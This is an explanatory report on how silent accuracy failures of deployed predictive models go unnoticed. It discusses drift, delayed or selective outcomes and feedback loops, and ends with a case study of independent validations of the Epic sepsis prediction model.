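# Who notices when a deployed predictive model silently fails, and how they find out

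## What a silent failure is and who is in a position to see it

A predictive model is a program that learns from past data to estimate an unknown quantity or the probability of an event. A hospital may use one to estimate each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a property company may use one to estimate a house's sale price. The developer is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its own work. Sometimes one company is both. "Operator" here means either one. A model counts as deployed once its estimates are used in real decisions.

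Ordinary software often fails in a way that people notice. A payroll program that can't find a file stops or prints an error message, and someone calls the IT department. A predictive model can fail while all the software around it works. It still takes in a row of numbers and returns a probability when the world no longer resembles the data it was trained on. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictive performance gets worse.

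A silent failure is a loss of accuracy that produces no error message, crash or other signal that reaches a person able to act. A failure is therefore still silent if its only warning goes to a log file nobody opens.

### What it means for a model to be right

Checking whether a model is right requires comparing its predictions with the actual outcomes, called ground truth. For example, if a clinic's model estimates the chance of pneumonia for 100 patients, someone has to compare those estimates with doctors' later findings about who had it.

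| Risk the model gave | Patients | Patients who had pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 6 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 2% | 50 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 10 |

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. This model is perfectly calibrated. It gave 20 patients a 30% risk of pneumonia, and six of them (30%) had it. The predictions in the other two rows also match the observed frequencies.

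The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten sick and 90 healthy patients make 900 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher score in 603 pairs and the same score in 214, so the AUC is (603 + 107)/900, or about 0.79.

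The other two measures depend on where the clinic sets its alarm. If the model flags everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or above, it flags 20 patients. Sensitivity, the share of true cases the model flags, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are true cases, is 6 out of 20, or 30%. If the clinic lowers the alarm to 10%, sensitivity rises to 90% and positive predictive value falls to 18%, though the model has not changed.

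These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give an extreme example using a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If every probability were divided by 100, a woman at very high risk of cancer would be advised against advanced surgery, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change.

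All four measures need the last column of the table. The model fills in only the first column, and the data for the last one arrive days or years later, or never.

### Drift and its three main forms

Drift is a change, after training, in the data a model receives or in the relation between those data and the outcome. Write X for the inputs (age, temperature, cough) and Y for the outcome (pneumonia or not). A model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, sorts the forms of drift by which part of this identity changes:

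$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X) = P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

The mildest case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), does not. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires primary-care practices in a rural area. Its patients may now be older, for instance, while an 80-year-old with a fever has the same risk as before. If the model learned that risk well, its predictions for 80-year-olds stay correct even though there are more of them. It fails only where its training data included too few such patients.

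Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, P(Y), while the distribution of features given the outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. In a pneumonia epidemic, for example, more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) points out that the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise substantially during an epidemic. If we add ten more pneumonia patients to the table, with the same mix of symptoms as the first ten, the top row holds 26 patients, 12 of them sick. The model still predicts a 30% risk for this group, but 46% have the disease. The AUC is still 0.79 and sensitivity is still 60%, while positive predictive value has risen from 30% to 46%, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard.

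The third form, concept drift, is a change in the relation between the inputs X and the outcome Y. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model of heart disease risk whose calibration worsened over the years, most plausibly because doctors had begun to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, widely. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the cough example shows, but it leaves the way the disease shows itself fixed. Concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged, and the standard tests that compare two samples of data cannot test for it directly, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

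Who notices a change also depends on how fast it happens. Statin use spread over years, but when American health care moved to a new edition of its diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories jumped or fell by more than 20% at once, according to insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, which the supplement cites. A sudden change like this happens on a date that someone in the IT department knows.

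### Two other problems that look like drift

Some models fail from the start because they are used somewhere other than where they were built. An algorithm to predict the course of rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital whose data it was built on, but 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients, according to the same supplement by Finlayson and colleagues. This seems to be common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC.

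Medical writers often use "dataset shift" both for drift and for a model that never worked at a site, which hides a practical difference. Drift follows a period of good performance, so an operator can compare this year with last year. A model that never worked has no good period to compare with, and a monitor (software that raises an alarm when a measure leaves its set range) will treat bad performance as normal if its baseline is the first month. A single late measurement cannot distinguish the two either, because an AUC of 0.74 in the third year could be a decline or the level from the first day. Telling them apart requires an external validation, a test on people, places or periods other than those used to build the model, done at the site near the start. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model for a while without showing clinicians its output.

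Managerial override is the opposite case. The model's estimate may be sound, but someone changes it before anyone acts on it. Suppose a model values a house at $300,000 and a manager adds 7% to win the sale. The company pays $321,000, loses money, and records a loss on a purchase "priced by the algorithm". To see what happened, an investigator needs both the model's estimate and the final price. Investors who sued the American property company Zillow allege that managers did raise offers by up to 7%, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised the complaint without ruling on its truth. Zillow may have had both problems, override and a flawed model. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024) puts more weight on management's choices than on the algorithm, but also argues that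 the pricing model had real shortcomings.

### Who can see what

Whoever notices a failure needs something to hold the predictions against. The parties differ mainly in what they have for that purpose.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the code, the results of tests before release | Outcomes at each place that uses the model |
| Deployer | Every input and output, and outcomes once they arrive | Staff whose job it is to join the two |
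| Front-line user | Single cases in which the model's answer clashes with experience | The full set of cases |
| Person judged by the model | Their own result and their own circumstances | Other people's results, and often the knowledge that a model played a part |
| Researcher | Predictions and outcomes side by side, if a deployer shares its records | Access, and speed |
| Statistical agency | An independent count of the same quantity for a whole population | The model's inputs and code |
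| Reporter | Documents, staff and the people affected | Raw data, unless someone hands them over |
| Investor | Losses, write-downs and unsold stock | Any failure that costs the company nothing |

In principle, the deployer is in the best position to notice a silent failure, and it can sometimes spot trouble even without outcome data. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* reported that daily alerts rose by 43% when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had cut their patient numbers by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore slightly more than doubled, a change that anyone counting alerts could see. The cause is less clear. One explanation was dataset shift, and another was that the remaining patients were sicker than those whose planned surgery the hospitals had cancelled, in which case many of the extra alerts may have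 been correct.

The deployer may not have anyone counting the model's errors. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. One, a computer scientist, doubted that it was a machine-learning researcher's role to make sure deployment goes well, and thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed by old software to take it on.

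That leaves the front-line user. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report when the model's predictions differ from their own judgement, and ask a governance committee to track accuracy and calibration. This division is sensible, but a clinician may be the first to suspect a failure and still be unable to show it, because each clinician sees few cases of any one kind. One person Owens and colleagues interviewed imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse notices a problem with one patient, another nurse had noticed something similar the year before, and each takes it for a one-off. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also observes that clinicians rarely have to show that they can interpret validation statistics.

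### Four moments of noticing

"Who noticed?" can have four answers, because different people may suspect a failure, prove it, act on it and learn of it from the news. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert deteriorates. In March a nurse starts to find the alarms odd. In September a university researcher links a year of alarms to patients' records and shows that the alert misses most cases. The hospital switches it off in November, and the public learns of the failure from a newspaper the following spring, more than a year after the nurse's first doubts.

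The order in which people discover a failure and act on it can vary. An operator may act on suspicion, before anyone has proved that the model is failing. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee responsible, described this in a medical journal in July 2021. The public may also learn of a failure first, and the operator may then act because of the publicity.

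The discovery channel is the route by which a failure first became known to someone who recognised it as one. Recognition requires more than suspicion but less than proof. A nurse who reports that an alert has stopped working has discovered the failure, but one who dismisses an odd alarm has not. One of the people Owens and colleagues interviewed recalled a hospital laboratory system (ordinary software, not a predictive model) that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher said that the data made no sense. That remark was the discovery, and proof presumably came later.

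### The claim under test

People who write about these failures often claim that outsiders notice them before the operator's own monitoring does. An outsider is anyone who neither built the model nor runs it, such as a patient, a house seller, a researcher or a reporter. Monitoring can also fail without an outsider being first to notice, as when a hospital's own nurse catches a failure that its monitor missed. In the interviews, most participants could describe specific model failures, and in nearly all of those examples someone, sometimes a member of staff, discovered the decline by chance or in an ad hoc way.

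A case counts against the claim if a monitor raised the alarm, someone at the operator understood it, and outsiders heard only afterwards. Such cases will be hard to find even if they are common. An operator whose monitor catches a problem early retrains the model and has little reason to write about it, whereas researchers and reporters publish what they find as part of their job. Published cases therefore overrepresent failures found by outsiders, and a simple tally of them would overstate the support for the claim by an unknown amount.

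Tests of the monitors themselves would help correct for this, but few come from live use. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

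## Why a model's operator may be unable to see the failure

An operator may not notice that its model is failing, even though it holds every input the model has received and every score it has returned. Some failures don't show up in those records, and others distort the outcomes the operator would use to check the model. These limits apply even to an operator that has money and skilled staff and wants to find failures.

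### Same inputs, different outcomes

Suppose the pneumonia clinic from the earlier example sees 1,000 patients a year. The model gives 200 of them a risk of 30%, 300 a risk of 10% and 500 a risk of 2%, so it predicts 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 cases. Then a new vaccine halves the risk in every group, but vaccination isn't one of the model's inputs. The next 1,000 patients have the same mix of ages, temperatures and coughs, but only 50 have pneumonia.

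An engineer who compares the two years will find the same average age, no missing fields, the same groups of 200, 300 and 500 patients, and the same prediction of 100 cases. Every test on the inputs or the scores passes, even though the model now estimates every patient's risk at twice its true value.

In notation, write P₀ for the probabilities before the vaccine and P₁ for those after it:

$$P_0(X,Y) = P_0(Y|X)\,P(X), \qquad P_1(X,Y) = P_1(Y|X)\,P(X)$$

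The distribution of inputs, P(X), is the same in both years. The score f(X) depends only on X, so its distribution is also the same, as is the distribution of anything else a monitor can calculate from inputs and scores. The monitor therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both years. If an engineer has set it to give a false alarm 5% of the time, it will still raise an alarm 5% of the time after the vaccine, and collecting data from more patients won't help.

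*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even with complete knowledge of the training data, including the outcomes, and of the new inputs, an operator can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases only if some assumption about the change leaves a single possible P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs.

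The same change in a model's inputs can imply very different performance, depending on what the operator assumes about its cause. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and 80 of them have a fever, as do 90 of the other 900. One month, the number of patients with a fever rises from 170 to 310. If pneumonia has become more common and its symptoms have stayed the same (label shift), 300 patients now have it, because 80% of 300 plus 10% of 700 is 310. If fevers have become more common but patients with and without a fever are as likely to have pneumonia as before (covariate shift), only about 163 have it. If a model flags everyone with a fever, about 77% of the patients it flags have pneumonia under label shift, and about 47% under covariate shift.

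Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, changed the relation between features and outcomes in records of 1.37 million Lending Club loans, but left the features alone. The readings of his four monitors, which tracked the inputs, the scores and two measures of the model's certainty, did not change at all. This result was inevitable because none of the monitors uses the outcome, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the argument.

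### Outcomes that arrive late or never

An operator could tell whether a model is failing by comparing its predictions with outcomes, but the outcomes may take a long time to arrive. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, while reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and learns each loan's outcome after 12 months will make about 12,000 more loans before it can check the first loan its model misjudged.

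Some outcomes never occur because the model's own decision prevents them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the decision-maker scores everyone, accepts those above a threshold, and observes outcomes only for the people it accepted. Suppose a lender accepts 600 applicants with an average predicted default risk of 5% and rejects 400 with an average of 30%. Among the 600, 30 default, as the model predicted. But the economy has improved for the kind of people the lender rejects, and only 40 of the 400 would have defaulted, not the predicted 120. The lender can't see this error because it has repayment records only for the accepted applicants, and for them the model looks well calibrated.

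A lending model that has become too lenient eventually produces unpaid loans, which the lender will notice. If the model becomes too harsh, the lender gets no such evidence, because applicants who are refused loans have no chance to repay or default. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed another crime, which is what the risk tool tries to predict.

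A weak model can also look strong when outcomes are recorded for only some patients. Suppose 100 of the clinic's patients have pneumonia and the model flags 60 of them. Doctors order a chest X-ray for every flagged patient but for only one in ten of the others, so they find four of the 40 cases the model missed. The clinic's records contain 64 cases, 60 of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is really 60%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper and cites more recent work in which testing a clinical model only on patients with a recorded outcome substantially distorted its measured performance.

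*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tries to fill this gap for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It evaluates the model in the ordinary way on patients whose outcomes are certain, and uses expert estimates of what would have happened to the rest. This is better than ignoring those patients, but it means judging the model partly against expert opinion instead of ground truth.

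### Predictions that change the outcome

Even prompt and complete outcomes can mislead, because people act on predictions. Suppose the model flags 100 patients whose true risk of a complication is 40%. Without treatment, 40 of them would have it. If doctors treat everyone the model flags and the treatment prevents half of the complications, 20 patients have one. The records then show that the model was right about 20 patients out of 100. In general, if p is the true risk without treatment and e is the share of events that treatment prevents, the measured positive predictive value, or precision, is

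$$\text{measured precision} = p(1-e)$$

The operator observes one number, and several histories are consistent with it.

| True risk p | Share prevented e | Measured precision | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | The model is right and the treatment does nothing |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | The model is right and the treatment works |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | The model has drifted and the treatment does nothing |
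| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The model has drifted and the treatment helps a little |

A fall in precision from 0.40 to 0.20 can mean that treatment is preventing illness in the patients the model flags, or that the model has drifted. If the treatment stopped working, precision would climb back to 0.40, and a dashboard would show an improvement while 20 more of every 100 flagged patients fell ill.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) points out that the better a model and the treatments it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. It also questions whether refitting the model to newer data is always the best response. One possible reason is that the newer data include the effects of treatment. Suppose 40 in 100 patients in a group have a complication if untreated, but only 20 in 100 do when the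 model's alarm prompts doctors to treat them. A model retrained on last year's records, when these patients were treated, will estimate their risk at 20%. If the alarm is set at 30%, the new model won't flag them, doctors will stop treating them, and 40 in 100 will have the complication again.

The distortion also affects patients the model doesn't flag. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, considered a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When doctors tend to treat high-risk patients, measured precision is too low, while the negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who aren't readmitted) is too high. The negative predictive value can rise, for example, when a worried doctor arranges a follow-up appointment for a patient with a low score. If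 the appointment prevents a readmission, the low score looks correct in the records.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can look good. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer and wants to cut back because of the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and stops treating the patients with the worst prognosis, who have fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

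To see how this affects the AUC, suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 would survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The table compares this hospital with one that uses a heart-attack model to decide whom to treat. The second hospital treats 100 high-risk patients, cutting their risk from 40% to 20%, and leaves 100 patients with a 10% risk untreated. All the figures are invented.

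| How doctors use the model | Result among 200 patients | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those at high risk of a heart attack | 20 fewer heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Withdraw radiotherapy from those with fast-growing tumours | 20 fewer survivors | 0.60 | 0.71 |

An operator who watched only the AUC would withdraw the heart model and keep the cancer model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, when a treatment helps patients in general and doctors reserve it for those with a good prognosis, the AUC can't fall after deployment, however good or bad the model was. Whether patients are worse off depends on what doctors did before. If doctors used to treat everyone, some patients now miss out on a useful treatment, but if they used to treat no one, some patients now receive it.

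Checking calibration works a little better, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. The check would show this gap but not its cause. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so they show that these reversals can happen, but not how often.

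Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient dies without it. The next version is trained on that death and others like it, and it predicts even lower survival for such patients.

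One response is to monitor only the patients whom doctors didn't treat, but these patients are unusual, since most have low scores. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that this method can still detect a change if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either doctors decide using only the prediction and other recorded facts, or the bias from whatever else they know stays constant over time. An operator can't easily confirm either condition from its own records. When doctors trust the model, they also leave few flagged patients untreated, so there is little evidence to monitor. If they treat 95 of every 100 flagged patients, the other five will have about two complications when the true risk is 40% and about one when it is 20%.

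An experiment would give a cleaner answer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers, withholding it from others, and comparing how their patients fare. This measures whether the model helps, but someone has to plan it before all caregivers have the model.

### When the monitor shares the model's definition

The outcome also has to be defined, often by the operator. Suppose a hospital counts a patient as having pneumonia if a doctor prescribed antibiotics within a day, and uses that definition both to train a model and later to check it. Of the hospital's patients, 100 have pneumonia, and doctors prescribed antibiotics to 60 of them within a day. The model flags 54 of those 60 and only six of the other 40. The hospital calculates a sensitivity of 54/60, or 90%, and the model passes. Reviewing the X-rays would give a sensitivity of 60/100, or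 60%.

The standard used to judge the model has contained this error since the first day, so the problem isn't drift. The 40 patients whom doctors overlooked are missing from both the training data and the test data. Critics have raised a similar concern about the definition of sepsis that Epic, an American health-records company, used for its alert.

A model's score can also affect the outcome used to check it. In the readmission example, Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model had earlier rated as high-risk. Those readmissions would then appear to confirm predictions that helped cause them. Automated substitutes for ground truth may also lack independence, because a second model that supplies the "correct" answers may drift along with the first, as Solozobov points out.

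### What monitoring can catch without outcomes

Defenders of input and score monitoring can reply that many failures don't involve subtle changes in P(Y\|X). For example, an operator can often see within minutes that a data feed has broken. Naveed and colleagues list the properties of incoming data that engineers monitor, and each corresponds to a familiar kind of fault.

| Property | An example of a fault | What the operator can see |
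|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A laboratory feed stops | Missing values jump |
| Agreement with the expected format | A supplier renames a column | Values no longer fit the field |
| Freshness | Yesterday's file arrives again | Time stamps stop advancing |
| Consistency | A laboratory changes its units | Results move by a constant factor |
| Match between training and live calculations | Two programs compute "age" differently | The same patient gets two values |
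| Stability of the input mix | A hospital takes over a rural clinic | The patients' average age rises |

Counting alerts helps operators notice a failure, as with the jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) observes that operators can also catch concept drift when the inputs change at the same time.

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy without outcomes. Garg and colleagues' method starts with old cases whose outcomes are known. If the model was right about 90% of them, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceeded. If only 75% of new cases exceed that level, it estimates that accuracy has fallen to 75%. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement instead. Its method generates many slightly different models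 that also fit the training data, and raises an alarm if they contradict the original much more often on new cases than on cases like those in the training data. Both methods rely on assumptions about how the data have changed. Neither would detect the failure in the vaccine example, because the patients look the same and the model is just as confident.

Input monitoring also reacts to changes that do no harm. Solozobov cites a study of working supply-chain models in which every statistical test of the inputs found a highly significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice. A monitor can also miss large changes. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a case in which the averages of two variables can move a long way along a particular line while a standard monitor's readings stay perfectly normal.

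There seem to be more tools for the easier problems. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, nine sources name measuring drift as a difficulty and 18 offer something to deal with it. Fifteen sources name missing ground truth as a difficulty, and eight address some part of it.

### What the theory predicts

The operator should be the first to notice a broken data feed, provided someone reads the alarms. When a failure leaves the inputs unchanged or distorts the operator's own record of outcomes, the first to notice should be someone with a measure of the outcome that neither the model's scores nor the operator's definition of it has influenced. That person can't notice until the measure arrives, so if it comes out once a year, the errors may continue for a year.

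Outsiders, such as researchers who review patients' charts or agencies that count cases for a whole country, often hold the outcome data that would reveal a model's failure. The operator can also hold it, since a lender's accounts record who repaid and a property company learns the price of every house it sells. Where nobody has this data, as with rejected loan applicants, whose repayment was never tested, the failure may never come to light and so be missing from any collection of documented cases.

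Checking who had the outcomes, and when, is a sharper test of the claim about outsiders. If an outsider noticed first because only the outsider had the outcomes, the limits described here are enough to explain it. If the operator had the same outcomes just as early, something else must explain it. Perhaps nobody was responsible for comparing the outcomes with the predictions, or the operator had a reason not to.

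## Validation studies by researchers: the Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model performed badly at a hospital whose own records held both the predictions and the outcomes. Epic, which sells health-record software, released the model in 2018. Several times an hour, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. When the problem became public, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's health-record software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

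### What the Michigan researchers measured

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened to patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They knew of no earlier independent test. Epic had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three other health systems.

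The comparison covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. During 2019 the hospital showed the alerts to staff on only two units, later three, and calculated scores for everyone else in the background. Wong and colleagues excluded patients on the units that showed alerts, so the alerts could not have changed the treatment of anyone in the study. This avoids the feedback problem that makes many records of deployed models hard to interpret.

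Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

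The model's sensitivity was 33% (843/2,552), and its positive predictive value was 12% (843/6,971). Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with an alert to find one with sepsis. If the hospital had picked 6,971 stays at random, about 463 would have been sepsis cases, so the model identified only about 380 more than chance.

Many of the 843 patients the model caught didn't need the alert, because they had received antibiotics in time. Wong and colleagues found only 183 who had not. The hospital would have had 38 alerts for each of those 183.

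### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because there is no single test for sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours.

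Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis cases, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, the senior researcher on the Michigan team, thought the codes were an unreliable guide to who was ill because hospitals and departments bill differently. He also saw a problem in training the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, because clinicians miss some cases.

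Singh nevertheless said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, according to the University of Michigan. Epic's numbers can be correct as a measure of how well the model predicts which patients clinicians will treat and bill for sepsis, but a hospital that buys an early-warning system wants to know which patients have sepsis that nobody has spotted yet. Epic could therefore have checked the model against its own definition of sepsis for years without finding a problem.

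### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported that the company recommended a higher alert threshold for physicians and nurses. This recommendation has some merit, since a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. Epic's own performance report gave a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*.

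The reply doesn't answer the criticism, though, because raising a threshold can only lower the number of cases caught, and at 6 the model was already missing two thirds of them. EHRIntelligence described a separate evaluation in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many patients and delayed detection. A new threshold would also leave the AUC of 0.63 unchanged. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

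Epic also replied that customers could see its accuracy data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Wong and colleagues had complained that vendors give customers confidential performance documents that no independent reviewer has checked. Singh said in ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that it's hard to know how far to trust such documents without an independent evaluation.

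Some hospitals got better results with Epic's model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a before-and-after comparison in which the original model had an AUC of 0.83 and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once clinicians received its alerts. But that comparison identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, which is close to Epic's own method. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a hospital running a sepsis campaign may diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if treatment did not improve.

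### Scores from before treatment began

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, asked whether the same model's alerts come before doctors start treating sepsis. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics for a patient at noon, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1 pm. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so at 12:20 its score jumps from 4 to 9 and triggers an alert. Measured against the formal criteria, the alert is 40 minutes early, but it comes 20 minutes after the doctor ordered antibiotics.

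The researchers analyzed 77,582 hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe illness, as the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers evaluated the model three times, each time with an earlier cut-off time.

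| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Before clinicians acted, the model could not distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, which suggests that most of its apparent skill came from the clinicians' own suspicions.

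An earlier cut-off makes the task harder because the record contains less. At the first order, the typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file, against 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that ignored what clinicians had ordered, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The two models were about equally good when the cut-off was the formal criteria, so Epic's model may have gained little from its extra inputs even then.

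*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem with timing in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The median warning time was zero minutes. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis. When the researchers counted only sepsis within six hours of an alert, the positive predictive value fell to 7.6% and sensitivity was 14.7%.

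### Poor from the start, or worse over time?

None of these results shows drift. Wong and colleagues reported one AUC for a ten-month period, with no earlier, higher AUC from the same hospital to compare it with. The model could have drifted between 2015, when Epic's training data end, and December 2018, when Michigan's data begin, but drift isn't needed to explain the gap between the company's numbers and the researchers'. In the 2024 figures, the model had an AUC of 0.87 at Michigan when late scores were included, higher than Epic had claimed. Most of the gap can therefore come from which scores each counted and which patients each called septic.

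Alerts from the Epic sepsis model jumped at 24 hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan reported. The jump is weak evidence that the model became less accurate. According to Kamran and colleagues, earlier research found that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts.

A study compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to pick out among patients who are already very sick.

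### Who noticed

This may look like a clear case of outsiders noticing first, since the researchers who published the validation were outside Epic. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) noted in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial that accompanied the 2021 paper, that the company had never published a validation of its own.

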